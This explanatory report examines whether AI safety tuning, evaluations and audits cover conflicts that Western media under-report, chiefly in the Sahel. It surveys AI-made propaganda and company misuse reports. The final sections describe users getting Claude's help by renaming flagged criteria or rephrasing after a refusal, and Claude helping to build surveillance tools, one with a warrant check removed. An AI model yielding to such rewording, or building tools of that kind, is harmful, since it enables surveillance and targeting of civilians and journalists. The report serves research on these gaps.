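# How well AI safety measures cover conflicts that Western media under-report

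## What the question is and how media attention is measured

AI companies train the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse harmful requests, resist propaganda and treat atrocities with care. This training may not work equally well for every war. People in Kyiv and in Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, can ask the same chatbot about the fighting near them. But language models learn mostly from text that people have written, and journalists have written far more in English about the war in Ukraine than about the one in Burkina Faso.

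The hypothesis is that AI safety measures protect people less in wars that Western media seldom report. The main case is Africa, especially the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara where the governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger are fighting jihadist insurgents. Some of the evidence is against the hypothesis. In principle, a company could tune a model so well in general that sparse news coverage of a particular war made no difference.

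### Safety tuning, evaluations and audits

Safety tuning is training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to avoid harmful or false answers. In one common method, people, or a second model following written rules, compare several answers to the same prompt and pick the best one. Training then makes the model more likely to give similar answers. Someone has to choose the prompts and recognise bad answers. Suppose a user asks for a social media post accusing the herders around a town in central Mali of hiding jihadists. A rater who follows the war in Mali would see possible incitement to a massacre, but one who doesn't might see a strongly worded political opinion and reward the model for writing it well.

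A safety evaluation is a test that a company runs on its own model, usually before release. Testers give the model harmful and innocent prompts and count how often it complies with the harmful ones and refuses the innocent ones. Companies publish the results in system cards. One system card from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has headings for child safety, suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, political bias and factual honesty in several languages. A harm gets a heading when someone at the company thinks it is likely and serious enough to write a test for.

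Developers also choose which languages to test. According to *Section 8*, a digest of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the company tested harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and found minimal differences between them. As far as language goes, this is reassuring for a French speaker in Ouagadougou, but it doesn't apply to someone who writes in Hausa, Bambara or Amharic. Translating the prompts into those languages would not be enough. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that safety training can degrade outside English and that a useful test must also fit the culture, institutions and threats of the place where people will use the model.

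In an audit, outsiders ask a chatbot that is already on the market a fixed set of questions and categorize its answers. Auditors who study propaganda need false claims to ask about, and the obvious source is the published work of fact-checkers. These auditors have little to start from when few fact-checkers cover a war.

Companies also monitor how people use their models after release. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that one layer can catch what another misses. But if the same people leave the same wars out of every layer, all the layers can miss the same problems.

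### What "protected less" could mean

At least four claims hide in the phrase, and a researcher can test each without the others:

1. Chatbots answer questions about under-covered conflicts less accurately.
2. Chatbots repeat propaganda about those conflicts more often.
3. Models refuse harmful requests less often when the request concerns such a conflict or arrives in one of its languages.
4. Companies detect misuse of their models less often in such conflicts.

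Evidence that a model does well on one safety measure is weak evidence that it does well on the others. A chatbot can get a death toll wrong without repeating propaganda. A model that refused every question about Sudan would have a perfect record on harmful requests about the country, but it couldn't tell a Sudanese reader which road was safe.

All four also require a comparison. If a chatbot gets a quarter of the questions about Mali wrong, that is a problem for Malians, but it shows a disparity only if the chatbot does better on similarly difficult questions about, say, Ukraine. The comparison is especially hard for misuse because outsiders mostly see the cases that companies choose to disclose. If a company reports no cases from a country, outsiders may not know whether it looked for any.

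### The attention ratio

An under-covered conflict, as the term is used below, is one that gets few English-language news articles for the amount of violence in it. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, turned this into a number for 22 countries, as groundwork for testing whether language models can forecast violence:

attention ratio = average monthly English-language news articles ÷ average monthly conflict events

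The events come from ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data), whose researchers read news, reports by aid and human rights groups, and information from local partners, and enter each incident by hand. ACLED publishes more than 375,000 events a year from over 5,000 sources. The ACLED codebook defines a violent event as a single altercation and sets no minimum number of deaths for a battle. A peaceful demonstration by three people also counts as an event.

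The articles come from GDELT (Global Database of Events, Language and Tone), which uses software, without human readers, to collect online news and code the events it mentions. *CEHA* (2024), a paper introducing a dataset on violence in the Horn of Africa, reports that GDELT lists more than 400 times as many events as ACLED. Many of these are duplicates because one news event can generate several rows, so Nemkova counted distinct web addresses instead of rows.

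For example, between January 2020 and February 2026 (74 months), GDELT indexed about 1.1 million articles on Ukraine and ACLED recorded 266,664 events there, or roughly 14,900 articles and 3,600 events a month. That is about 4.1 articles per event. Nemkova's published figure is 4.21, and the difference comes from rounding the article count.

Myanmar has 0.29 articles per event, South Sudan has 1.02, and Israel has 63.9. Nemkova's headline figure, a 224-fold gap, is Israel's ratio divided by Myanmar's (the rounded ratios give 220).

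Ukraine's ratio of media attention to events is about halfway between Myanmar's and Israel's in multiplicative terms. It is about 15 times Myanmar's, and Israel's is about 15 times Ukraine's. Ukraine's ratio is only about four times South Sudan's. Nemkova writes that Myanmar and South Sudan receive roughly 15 to 220 times less attention per event than Ukraine, Lebanon or Iran, but the listed ratios support a range of about 4 to 42.

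Belarus and Poland rank near Israel at the top of the scale because ACLED records almost no conflict in either country. Nemkova kept them in as a kind of control. Israel's figure is probably high partly because ACLED files events under the territory where they happened. An air strike on Gaza therefore counts towards Palestine, while many of the articles about it presumably count towards Israel.

Nemkova sorts the countries into three tiers:

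| Articles per event | Countries in sub-Saharan Africa | Countries elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | Burkina Faso, Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), Somalia, South Sudan | Myanmar, Yemen |
| More than 2, up to 10 | Ethiopia, Mali, Nigeria, Sudan | Colombia, Haiti, Lebanon, Mexico, Palestine, Syria, Ukraine |
| More than 10 | none | Belarus, Iran, Israel, Poland |

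"African" and "under-covered" are therefore different categories. Of the nine sub-Saharan countries in the sample, five are in the lowest tier and four are in the same tier as Ukraine. Mali is in Ukraine's tier, while neighbouring Burkina Faso is in the lowest, although their insurgencies overlap. Two of the seven countries in the lowest tier are in Asia. (Nemkova places all seven in sub-Saharan Africa or Southeast Asia, but Yemen is in neither.) A test that finds a chatbot doing badly on Mali and well on Ukraine has not, on this measure, compared an under-covered war with a well-covered one, so other explanations, such as language or the chatbot's choice of sources, are worth considering.

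The tiers are coarse, and two countries in the middle one can differ by up to a factor of five. Niger, the third central Sahel state, is not in the sample.

### How far to trust the ratio

The most obvious limit of the GDELT count is language. Nemkova describes GDELT as a primarily English-language index that largely lacks reporting in Bambara, Hausa, Tigrinya or Burmese. That may be too simple, because GDELT Project's *GDELT Translingual* describes machine-translating news from 65 languages before coding it. Those languages include French, Arabic, Swahili and Somali, but not Hausa, Amharic or Burmese. GDELT Project's *Translingual 2.0 Now Online* announces a later version that handles 109 languages and dialects. Nemkova mentions no step for removing translated articles, so the count may include some French and Arabic journalism.

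Nemkova calls the ratios conservative partly because they leave out local-language reporting. For journalism as a whole, this omission seems to overstate the gap, since counting every article in Burmese would make Myanmar look better covered. A stronger defence of counting only English articles is that English text makes up a large share of what language models learn from, so English coverage is the relevant kind. This is a reasonable assumption, but Nemkova had no access to the training data of the models in the study and could not check how closely that data follows the news.

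The ratio also measures the volume of coverage, not its quality. If fifty websites reprint a wire story at separate addresses, it presumably counts fifty times, while one careful investigation counts once. The articles may not all concern conflict, either. Nemkova's method includes a filter for conflict-related event codes, but Nemkova writes in the limitations that the count includes all types of news, which would overstate conflict coverage for politically prominent countries.

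The denominator comes from ACLED, which can record only what somebody has reported. *Conflict, mobility and fragmentation in the African interurban network* (2026) finds that event counts in ACLED's African data rise with a country's population, which could reflect more violence or more people able to report it. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) explains that the newest counts are too low because reports arrive late, though averaging over 74 months should remove most of this error.

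Nemkova reasons that if ACLED misses events in countries with little press access, their true ratios must be even lower and the real gap wider. That holds where ACLED's sources are sparse, but in some of the least-covered countries they are not. ACLED's *Sourcing* (2023) describes using local partners to fill reporting gaps in Myanmar and to make up for media fatigue in the Congo. Good local recording raises the event count, which lowers the ratio. Myanmar's 0.29 therefore partly reflects how well ACLED covers Myanmar, and it would be unwise to rely on the exact ranking of countries.

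### Other ways of counting

Event counts treat a small protest and a massacre as one event each, so a measure based on deaths is a useful check. The Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, published one in Vision of Humanity's *Unequal attention* (2025). In 2023, the median high-income country had 1,663 articles per civilian death in conflict and the median low-income country had 17.4, nearly a hundredfold difference. The high-income figure needs some caution because rich countries have few such deaths, so a handful of heavily reported ones will produce a very high ratio.

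Coverage depended on the type of war as well as the country's wealth. Wars between states drew about 870 articles per civilian death, civil wars about 37, and civil wars with foreign involvement about 18. All five countries with the least coverage per death had civil conflicts, and four of them were in Africa. Because most African wars are civil wars, it is hard to tell from these figures how much of the neglect is due to the wars being in Africa.

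Both measures draw on GDELT and ACLED, or on similar databases. For *Humanitarian Crisis Coverage Report*, Dragomir and Marks (2025) instead searched Google News for coverage of ten humanitarian crises in English-language outlets from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and Ireland. They also included Al Jazeera English and the state outlets RT (Russia) and IRNA (Iran). A language model helped discard irrelevant results, leaving 78,667 articles. Human checkers agreed with the model's decisions 93% of the time.

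| Crisis | Start date used | Articles per day | People in need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza | October 2023 | 58.5 | 3.3 million |
| Ukraine | February 2022 | 19.4 | 12.7 million |
| DRC | March 2022 | 1.5 | 21.2 million |
| Chad | July 2009 | 0.06 | 7.8 million |

Chad's figure is about one article every 17 days across all the outlets. Some of these comparisons are unfair because the counts start at different times. Gaza's average covers under two years of intense war, while Chad's covers about sixteen years, including quiet periods. Ukraine and the DRC are the fairest pair to compare because their counts begin a month apart. Ukraine received 13 times as many articles as the DRC, or about 22 times as many per person in need.

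Ethiopia's ranking depends on how coverage is measured. Its coverage per event puts it in the same tier as Ukraine. But Dragomir and Marks found 20 times more coverage of Ukraine than of Ethiopia, which implies about one article a day for Ethiopia, fewer than for the DRC. Vision of Humanity also lists Ethiopia among the countries whose conflicts received very little coverage. Ethiopia is probably best treated as a borderline case of under-coverage, and Burkina Faso, where coverage is low both per event and per death, as a clear one.

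Vision of Humanity counted 134 *New York Times* articles on the Gaza war in a single month of 2014, and four or five a month on the civil war in the Central African Republic, which killed at least twice as many people. *The World at War* (2020), a study of 36 years of the newspaper's international news, found that stories about poor countries dealt more with conflict than other stories did, and more often tied events to American interests. A reader or an AI model that learned about such a country from the *Times* would therefore have learned largely about its wars.

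### Why some wars go unreported

Journalists who cover these wars give overlapping reasons for the lack of coverage. In *Why some wars are ignored*, Oladipo (2026) points to distance, newsroom bias and tired audiences. Samuel Getachew, an Ethiopian journalist interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *Why some wars don’t make headlines*, remembers a Canadian editor telling him in the 1990s that Ethiopia was too fringe a subject for a mostly white readership. He attributes this to commercial pressure, not racism. Lydia Namubiru, who edits the pan-African newspaper *The Continent*, has some sympathy with editors who put their audience first, but thinks they have an outdated idea of who that audience is.

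Money has also become scarcer. The American aid agency USAID supported more than 700 news organisations around the world, with an annual media budget of $268 million, until the White House cut its funding in 2025.

Conflicts also go under-reported for reasons that have little to do with Western taste, such as reporters' lack of access. For much of the first year of Sudan's war, which began in April 2023, the army refused many foreign reporters visas at Port Sudan, and heavy fighting usually made the route from Chad too dangerous, according to Nieman Reports' *Sudan's Journalists Risk Everything to Cover a War the World Ignores*. Coverage of Sudan dropped after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. The army began to let in more journalists in March 2024, but the surest way to travel was with its own units, which controlled what reporters could see. Sudanese reporters have done most of the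 work of covering the war, and at least 32 of them have died since it began.

In Burkina Faso, the military government has suspended ten media outlets, including *The Guardian* and Germany's Deutsche Welle. A journalist there, whom the Reuters Institute calls Frank to protect him, said that reporters can still cover routine news, but on security or terrorism they must praise the government or keep quiet. He also complained that Western colleagues distrust local reporters and insist on seeing for themselves, which the government makes very difficult.

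Censorship of this kind reduces the number of articles and changes who writes the ones that remain. The change in who writes them matters if scarce coverage leaves what researchers call a data void, a topic on which unreliable sources fill the gap. Sudan's army and the paramilitary force it is fighting both publish websites, social media posts and newspapers in PDF form. Nihal Abdellatif of the Sudanese fact-checking group Beam Reports told Nieman Reports that both sides deliberately plant false information in them.

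## Investigations of influence operations in the Sahel

In the central Sahel, as in Sudan, the people fighting the war also produce much of what the public hears about it. Soldiers took power in Mali in 2020 and again in 2021, in Burkina Faso twice in 2022, and in Niger in July 2023. The three juntas fell out with France, the former colonial power, and with ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc. In September 2023 they formed the Alliance of Sahel States (AES), and all three turned to Russia for military help. Mali's junta had already hired mercenaries from Russia's Wagner Group. Wagner's successor, the state-controlled Africa Corps, now fights alongside the Malian army.

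Their main enemies in Mali are JNIM, a jihadist group affiliated with al-Qaeda, and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a mostly Tuareg movement that wants independence for the north. The two groups made a tactical alliance in 2025, and their attacks on 25 April 2026 killed Mali's defence minister and drove the army and Africa Corps out of the northern town of Kidal.

All these parties make propaganda, some of it as part of influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert efforts to shape what a public believes. Chatbot auditors depend on published records of false claims, and for the Sahel those records come mostly from a small number of journalists, fact-checkers and think tanks.

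### Generative AI in Mali's war

The Timbuktu Institute, a think tank in Dakar, published *Algorithms at War* on 9 September 2026. Its researchers compared how four parties to the war in Mali use generative AI, and they call the country an "open-air laboratory" for the technology, according to Africanews' *Mali's information war is increasingly being shaped by AI* (2026).

JNIM uses generative AI least, but in June 2026 its media arm, Az-Zallaqa, published AI-made posters advertising films of the April attacks. Sud Quotidien's *In Mali, generative AI joins the information war*, the fullest account of the study, lists the flaws that helped the researchers recognise the posters as AI-made, such as buildings that merge into vegetation and backgrounds that dissolve into blotches. The films themselves were real, according to allAfrica's *AI Deepfakes and Fake Fighters Reshape Mali's Information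 War* (2026), a report by the French broadcaster RFI.

The FLA's supporters are more inventive. Their TikTok star is Azzghim, an artificial Tuareg fighter who rails against Africa Corps. The researchers spotted pixel errors, unnatural movements and faulty sound in his videos. One account with 207,000 followers only reposts and remixes his videos, and another features a teenage boy who also appears to be artificial. An invented fighter is useful because nobody can capture or interrogate him. Members or sympathisers run these accounts unofficially, so it is unclear how far the FLA's leaders direct them.

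A pro-government TikTok account with more than 436,000 followers posts AI-made celebrations of the Malian army and Africa Corps. One video, showing the army recapturing Kidal, reached 4.7 million views. The institute says the junta and Africa Corps have adopted AI in a professional, state-level way. But Sud Quotidien reports that an individual in Bamako runs the account. He could equally be an enthusiast or an employee.

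The institute ranks Africa Corps as the most sophisticated user. The institute's director, Bakary Sambe, told RFI that Africa Corps is the best-documented case in the study, but much of that documentation comes from other organisations. OpenAI and Meta identified a Russian operation in 2024 that addressed readers across sub-Saharan Africa, not Malians in particular. French, British and European Union bodies jointly reported on African Initiative, a Moscow news agency that acts as Africa Corps's media arm. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how much attention investigators had already paid to each side. The study's evidence includes no OpenAI report on JNIM or the FLA, which could mean that they use such tools less or that fewer people have looked.

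The study's most alarming passages are forecasts. Sambe expects that automatic translation could let JNIM recruit in about 15 regional languages, with different messages for young Fulani herders and poor city dwellers, and that dubbed audio could reach people who cannot read. The researchers did not find JNIM doing any of this.

allAfrica's *Le Timbuktu Institute analyse l'intégration de l'intelligence artificielle dans la guerre informationnelle* (2026) reports that the pro-government material is considered more effective because the AES governments have tightened control of national media and cut off foreign outlets. A Malian who sees a TikTok video showing the recapture of Kidal therefore has fewer places to check whether it happened.

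### Where the count of 189 campaigns comes from

Sambe also told RFI that researchers had counted 19 Russian disinformation campaigns in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger since 2018. The figure comes from *Mapping a Surge of Disinformation in Africa*, dated 13 March 2024, and does not cover later campaigns. Its publisher, the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, is an academic institution within the US Defense Department.

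"Mapping a Surge of Disinformation in Africa", a 2024 report from the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, counts 189 documented disinformation campaigns across Africa, almost four times as many as in 2022. It attributes 80 of them to Russia, which is 42 percent, though the report gives the share as "nearly 40 percent". West Africa had 72 campaigns, more than any other region. African countries in conflict faced a median of five.

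News outlets have repeated the count ever since, not always accurately, as can happen when few people research a subject. The Week's *Burkina Faso's misinformation war* says Russia has run the 19 Sahel campaigns "since March 2024", but that is when the center published its count, not when the campaigns began. Sud Quotidien calls the AES the second-largest sponsor of disinformation in Africa, but the center said this of the juntas in Mali and Burkina Faso, and only about West Africa. In November 2026, YAC News' *Russian networks and Israeli contractors spread disinformation across Africa* still led with 80 out of 189.

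The original has limits too. The center says its total is surely an undercount. The number of documented campaigns also rises when more people look for them, so the fourfold rise need not mean that disinformation itself quadrupled. Each campaign counts once, whether it reached a thousand people or ten million. The count covers only Africa, so it cannot show whether Malians face more manipulation than Ukrainians do, and it predates nearly all of the AI-made material described here.

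### Influencers and paid articles

Much of the pro-Russian content in the region comes from real people talking to a camera. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) studied six of them in *Pro-Kremlin influencers target audiences in the Alliance of Sahel States* (2025), with support from the European Media and Information Fund. The two best known are Nathalie Yamb, a Swiss-Cameroonian activist, and Kemi Seba, who was born in France to Beninese parents and advises Niger's government. Each has more than two million followers across platforms. All six present themselves as part of the Alliance's community, although ISD found no clear personal ties to it.

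ISD's researchers collected 429 YouTube videos and 76 posts on X. They used AI tools to transcribe and summarise the videos, then coded everything by hand.

| Narrative | YouTube | X |
|---|---|---|
| Russia is a reliable partner | 44% | 41% |
| Kremlin views of the war in Ukraine | 28% | 34% |
| Ukraine supports terrorism in the Sahel | 15% | 3% |
| Western countries support terrorism | 1% | 9% |

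These shares describe only part of what the influencers talk about. ISD kept a video only if its transcript mentioned Russia, Ukraine, Putin or Zelensky, and it used the same keywords to find many of the X posts, so Russia and Ukraine were bound to dominate.

According to Sambe, Africa Corps used AI to spread the third narrative after the defeat at Kidal, claiming that France and Ukraine had equipped the attackers. The claim about Ukraine has some basis. ISD notes that a Ukrainian military intelligence spokesman said rebels had received "necessary information" for an attack in July 2024, and that the broadcaster ARTE reported in 2025 that Ukrainian soldiers were training the FLA. A chatbot would therefore be wrong to deny any Ukrainian role in northern Mali, but if it repeated the Africa Corps version, it would be passing on a defeated force's unproven excuse. A list of true and false claims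 is not much help here, because the answer depends on which attack and what sort of support the user means.

AI played a minor part in these influencers' output. ISD describes only one clear AI forgery in the collection, a video in which a Ukrainian soldier appears to apologise to Putin in AI-generated French. The original video shows the Ukrainian poet Pavlo Vyshybaba reading a poem he wrote for his daughter. The fake got 4,682 views, while videos claiming that terrorists in the Sahel had obtained weapons meant for Ukraine typically got between 50,000 and 200,000.

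Articles may matter more than videos for a language model, which learns mostly from text. *In the Sahel, journalists, activists and NGOs in the crosshairs* (Peruchon and Layan, 2026) draws on a 1,400-page leak that the newspaper *The Continent* obtained and shared with Forbidden Stories, an investigative journalism group. The documents describe a network known internally as "the Company", which works under Russia's foreign intelligence service. The network's financial records list more than 700 articles that West African outlets published between June and October 2024 for payments of $250 to $700. The articles promoted the AES, supported the juntas and criticised sanctions and Western troops.

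At those rates, and assuming one payment per article, the articles cost between $175,000 and $490,000 in total. They appeared on genuine news sites, so a filter that blocks known Russian propaganda outlets would let them through. In a country with few independent newspapers, they could make up a noticeable share of what exists online about an event. Peruchon and Layan did not test whether any model had learned from them.

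### The cult of Ibrahim Traoré

Burkina Faso's leader, Captain Ibrahim Traoré, has inspired far more AI content than anyone else in the region. In August 2024, DFRLab's *TikTok accounts target West Africa with AI-generated content promoting Putin* described French-language accounts that praised Putin and the Sahel's rulers. The amount of content increased sharply in the spring of 2025, after an American general, Michael Langley, told the US Senate that Burkina Faso's gold was being used to protect the junta.

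*Deepfakes, celebrities, and fake news used to glorify the junta leader* (BBC, 2025) found that hundreds of AI-made videos had appeared since late April. In one, Beyoncé climbs onto an armoured vehicle in combat gear. In another, which has 4.5 million views, a flight attendant asks Traoré to give up his business-class seat to a Frenchman. Its maker had labelled it fiction, but many other YouTube channels retold it as fact. Data from Code for Africa, a non-profit that investigates disinformation, showed 165 Facebook accounts using identical wording to claim that Putin had sent special forces to protect Traoré from the United States. Their posts drew 10.9 million views in ten days.

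For CJID's *Inside the AI-driven Propaganda Elevating Burkina Faso’s Leader, Ibrahim Traore*, Nigerian fact-checkers located 23 videos on nine YouTube channels in Africa and the United States. They found no truth in the claims that Burkina Faso had paid off its national debt or that Traoré had met Donald Trump in Doha. They also ran a clip about his supposed aircraft and smartphone company through a deepfake scanner that combines four detection models, which returned scores of 90%, 38%, 34% and 0%. The scanner labelled the clip a deepfake, but scores so far apart are a reason not to rely on such tools alone.

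The videos contrast sharply with the war in Burkina Faso. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies links 17,775 deaths there to militant Islamist violence in the three years after Traoré's coup, up from 6,630 in the three years before. Its researchers think the true figures are probably higher because much of the data relies on independent reporting, which the junta suppresses. This suppression also helps create a data void, with fewer articles to contradict the videos.

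Sources disagree about who is behind the fake AI videos that promote Burkina Faso's junta. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies says that Traoré's two brothers orchestrate the campaign with support from Russian advisers. A Burkinabe communications specialist, speaking anonymously in AFP's *Fake AI videos of R. Kelly, pope spread cult of Burkina junta* (2025), described a "digital army" that works for the junta and is led by an activist in the United States. The specialist ruled out direct Russian links but said that Russia amplifies the results. An American researcher, also anonymous, told AFP that some reports had found Russian connections.

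Money explains some of the pro-Traoré content. A 33-year-old Nigerian fan who made a video of Traoré with the singer R. Kelly told the BBC he had earned $2,000 from it on YouTube. PRNigeria, a Nigerian news site, found a channel that had collected 71.5 million views from 133 videos in under a year, with stories such as Traoré turning down a billion dollars from Walmart. The Lowy Institute's *How Burkina Faso's strongman became Indo-Pacific's unlikely hero* describes the material's spread beyond Africa to Vanuatu, Papua New Guinea, the Solomon Islands and Indonesia.

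The same false story may come from a state employee, a sincere admirer or someone who wants advertising revenue. A company whose safety measures look for covert state operations might reasonably ignore a fan making music videos, even though the fan's work could mislead more people than the state's.

### Accounts that attack the juntas

Influence operations also target the juntas. In March 2026, RFI's fact-checking unit and France 24's Observers team traced about ten accounts on X, Facebook and TikTok that pose as news outlets and attack the governments of the Alliance of Sahel States (AES). The reporters mapped the network from the accounts' subscribers, shares and likes, and linked it to at least ten disinformation campaigns. The findings appear in allAfrica's *How a Disinformation Network Is Destabilising the Alliance of Sahel States*.

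Early on 1 March, an account called Scoop Africa posted an AI-generated clip in which a presenter on Burkina Faso's state television appeared to announce that Traoré was sending two infantry battalions to defend Tehran. Another account, La Dépêche africaine, shared it four minutes later. The broadcaster disowned the clip, but one post of it on X passed 500,000 views. Scoop Africa has only 2,000 followers on X. It had previously operated as Le Continent and then as "Nikolai Piotr Melnikov", a supposed Russian whistleblower. Other fakes from the network included a notice in the style of Russia's Sputnik agency telling Russians to leave Mali, and a fake TASS dispatch about testing a Russian vaccine on Burkinabe citizens.

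Nobody has established who runs the accounts. Facebook's information places most of the pages in Côte d'Ivoire, whose government has itself been a target of pro-AES disinformation. Kent (2026) observes in *Propaganda wars*, an opinion article for *The Hill*, that the accounts suit French interests and that France has run clandestine accounts in Africa before. A French foreign ministry spokesperson declined to comment to him. RFI and France 24 are French state-owned broadcasters that the AES governments have suspended, so they had little reason to expose a network that flatters France and attacks the juntas, which makes their findings more credible.

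The researcher Philip Brant told RFI that false reports of massacres make people less likely to believe true ones. Human rights groups accuse the Malian army, Wagner and Burkina Faso's forces of killing civilians, and repeated fakes make it easier for the two countries' governments to dismiss the evidence. A model trained to resist only pro-Russian claims could be very vulnerable to these forgeries, since they resemble the criticism of the juntas that a Western reader would expect to be true.

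Investigators have looked much less at influence operations that aren't Russian. The institutions that pay for research on the Sahel include the US Defense Department, a European media fund and the Ukrainian government, none of them neutral about Russia. Smart (2026) wrote *Russian Influence Tradecraft in the Central Sahel (2019-2025)* for Ukraine's Office of Strategic Communications and Information Security. It is a careful report that draws mostly on existing sources, grades its confidence as low, medium or high, and does not name an operator based on similar messages alone. But Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, asked about Russian influence, so that is what the report covers. A chatbot developer who built a test from the published research would have many questions about Kremlin narratives and few about anything else.

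### How automated these operations are

People still seem to be in charge of every operation described so far. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues consider what would happen if that changed. The paper is a risk analysis by academics, mostly at Norwegian institutions, and not an investigation. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities or roles, share information, adapt to how people respond and pursue a common goal with some autonomy. They see no clear evidence yet that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale.

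They set out four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary their messages.
2. People direct several fake personas, each with its own identity.
3. AI agents adjust messages and targets with less supervision.
4. The agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

Most of the Traoré videos would fall on the first level. Azzghim and the false news outlets come closer to the second. Nothing the investigators found in the Sahel clearly reaches the third.

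Schroeder and colleagues chose Mali because they considered it a place where such tools could do especially serious harm, so it isn't typical of Africa. They describe a fragmented public sphere in which the army, rebels, jihadists, foreign governments and Malians abroad compete to explain events. In one survey they cite, about 68% of Malian journalists and media workers worried about censorship or censored themselves, especially on security and justice. Other research they cite found that pressure and poor access to reliable sources can steer fact-checkers in Mali and Ethiopia away from sensitive political claims. An auditor may therefore find no fact-checks for the claims that most need checking.

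Ethiopia is an example of a government that organises influence operations itself. During the civil war of 2020 to 2022, officials and supporters used Twitter to portray the Tigrayan leadership as a threat to the nation's existence and Western criticism as neo-colonial. The government has since built what researchers call a "media army", with paid activists and influencers. Some former officials and pro-government accounts have amplified AI-made images, video and music about Ethiopia's wish for access to the Red Sea. The state's communicators also use the language of fact-checking, so a model that treats pages labelled as fact-checks as reliable could pick up propaganda from them.

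According to Schroeder and colleagues, models write poorly in many African languages, which makes a fully automated campaign in Bambara or Tigrinya harder to run. But moderators and detection tools also work poorly in those languages, and an attacker can hire a local speaker or switch to French. The researchers therefore expect mixed operations, in which people with local knowledge use AI to produce content in bulk.

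Online influence operations have limited reach for now. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and radio is still the most widely used news source in the 38 African countries the pollster Afrobarometer surveyed. But journalists, teachers and officials are more likely than others to be online, and what they see can spread by radio and word of mouth, without the clues that might have exposed a fake.

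### What outsiders can and cannot see

Investigators can show that an operation exists, which accounts take part and, with a leak or a careless operator, who pays. They have much more difficulty showing that it changed anyone's mind. A 2024 survey by Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which ISD cites, found that nine in ten Malians were satisfied with their country's cooperation with Russia, but only 14% had confidence in Russian mercenaries to improve security. Propaganda may have produced the high satisfaction, but so may anger at France, whose nine-year military campaign failed to stop the violence. People living under a junta may also have been guarded in their answers. ISD concludes that it cannot tell how far the influencers reflect opinions that Malians already held. Smart likewise separates measurable effects from plausible and uncertain ones, and does not claim to have proved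 that the operations persuaded people.

None of these investigators systematically tested whether chatbots repeat the claims. Chatbots might, since Schroeder and colleagues describe attempts by states to flood the web with slanted material so that language models learn or retrieve it, a practice known as LLM grooming. But most of the Sahel material is video, and a TikTok clip with millions of views may leave little text for a model to learn from, so a paid article that hardly anyone read could affect chatbots more.

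The tools are the hardest part to trace. Pixel errors suggest that an AI model generated Azzghim, but investigators cannot tell from them which model it was, or whether it first refused and his maker got around the refusal. Only a company that runs a model can look up what its users asked for, and it has no such records for a model that someone has downloaded. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which small models running on ordinary computers wrote short political messages in the voices of invented people.

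## What AI companies report about misuse in African conflicts

Anthropic and OpenAI both search their own records for misuse and publish reports on accounts they banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) came out on 10 September and covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It is mostly about Russia, China and Iran, but six of its cases concern Africa. Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026) opens its summary with one of these, the Mali case.

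### Phone surveillance in Mali

A single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, the ANSE. The system, Lakana 360, monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and a language model can write a dossier on the user of any phone number. The system can also recognise people by voice after they change SIM cards, infer secret meetings and match people with the national biometric registry.

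Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. The consultant had the warrant check removed from the code that writes the dossiers. The system keeps its data indefinitely.

The system also flags people who use encryption or a VPN, which hides what someone does online. Mali's junta has cut off foreign news outlets that a VPN can help people reach, so those flagged may include people looking for independent news about the war. Anthropic cites reports from the US State Department and Human Rights Watch that Malian security services have detained and abducted journalists, opposition figures and activists.

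Claude did the software engineering, but other models running on local machines produce the dossiers. Anthropic banned the consultant's account and added detection for similar activity, but acknowledges that these steps do not affect the system already in use.

Anthropic mentions no refusals in the Mali case, but it does report some in a similar Iranian case, where two units linked to the security services used 16 accounts to build surveillance tools. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with much of the software. A request to speed up a database of phone records looks much the same whether it comes from a telephone company or a spy agency. Iran is one of the most heavily covered countries in Nemkova's sample, so this weakness seems to depend more on the kind of task than on a lack of news coverage.

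### Anthropic's influence cases

Both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for material confined to one community on one platform, to 6. Category 4 means the material reached mainstream media. The scale measures how far content travelled, not whether anyone believed it.

Anthropic gave its highest rating, a 4, to an operation in the Central African Republic (CAR), one of the least-covered countries by articles per event. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to prepare daily material for Radio Lengo Songo. The Wagner Group created and funded the station in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. The user supplied pro-Russian and anti-French talking points and told Claude to avoid formatting that would reveal the text as AI-generated. Anthropic linked the user to Politology, a Wagner and Africa Corps influence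 branch that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in late 2023.

Claude also helped manage the staff. It wrote contracts that required loyalty to the CAR's president and to Russia, and drew up criteria for scoring journalists' articles. The operators scored the articles and asked Claude which staff to keep or dismiss. When Claude flagged the political criteria, the user gave them neutral names and continued. The operators also used the account to keep files on opposition politicians and to forge documents from the defence ministry and the gendarmerie.

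Claude refused when the user asked it to name real people as militants so that security forces would target them. The user then switched to accusations from anonymous sources. The refusal is the clearest example in the African cases of safety tuning preventing a specific harm, and it happened in a war that few Western journalists cover. Executive Digest's *Oposição centro-africana pede investigação sobre operação russa com uso de IA* (2026) reports that an opposition coalition in the CAR called for an investigation into the operation later in September.

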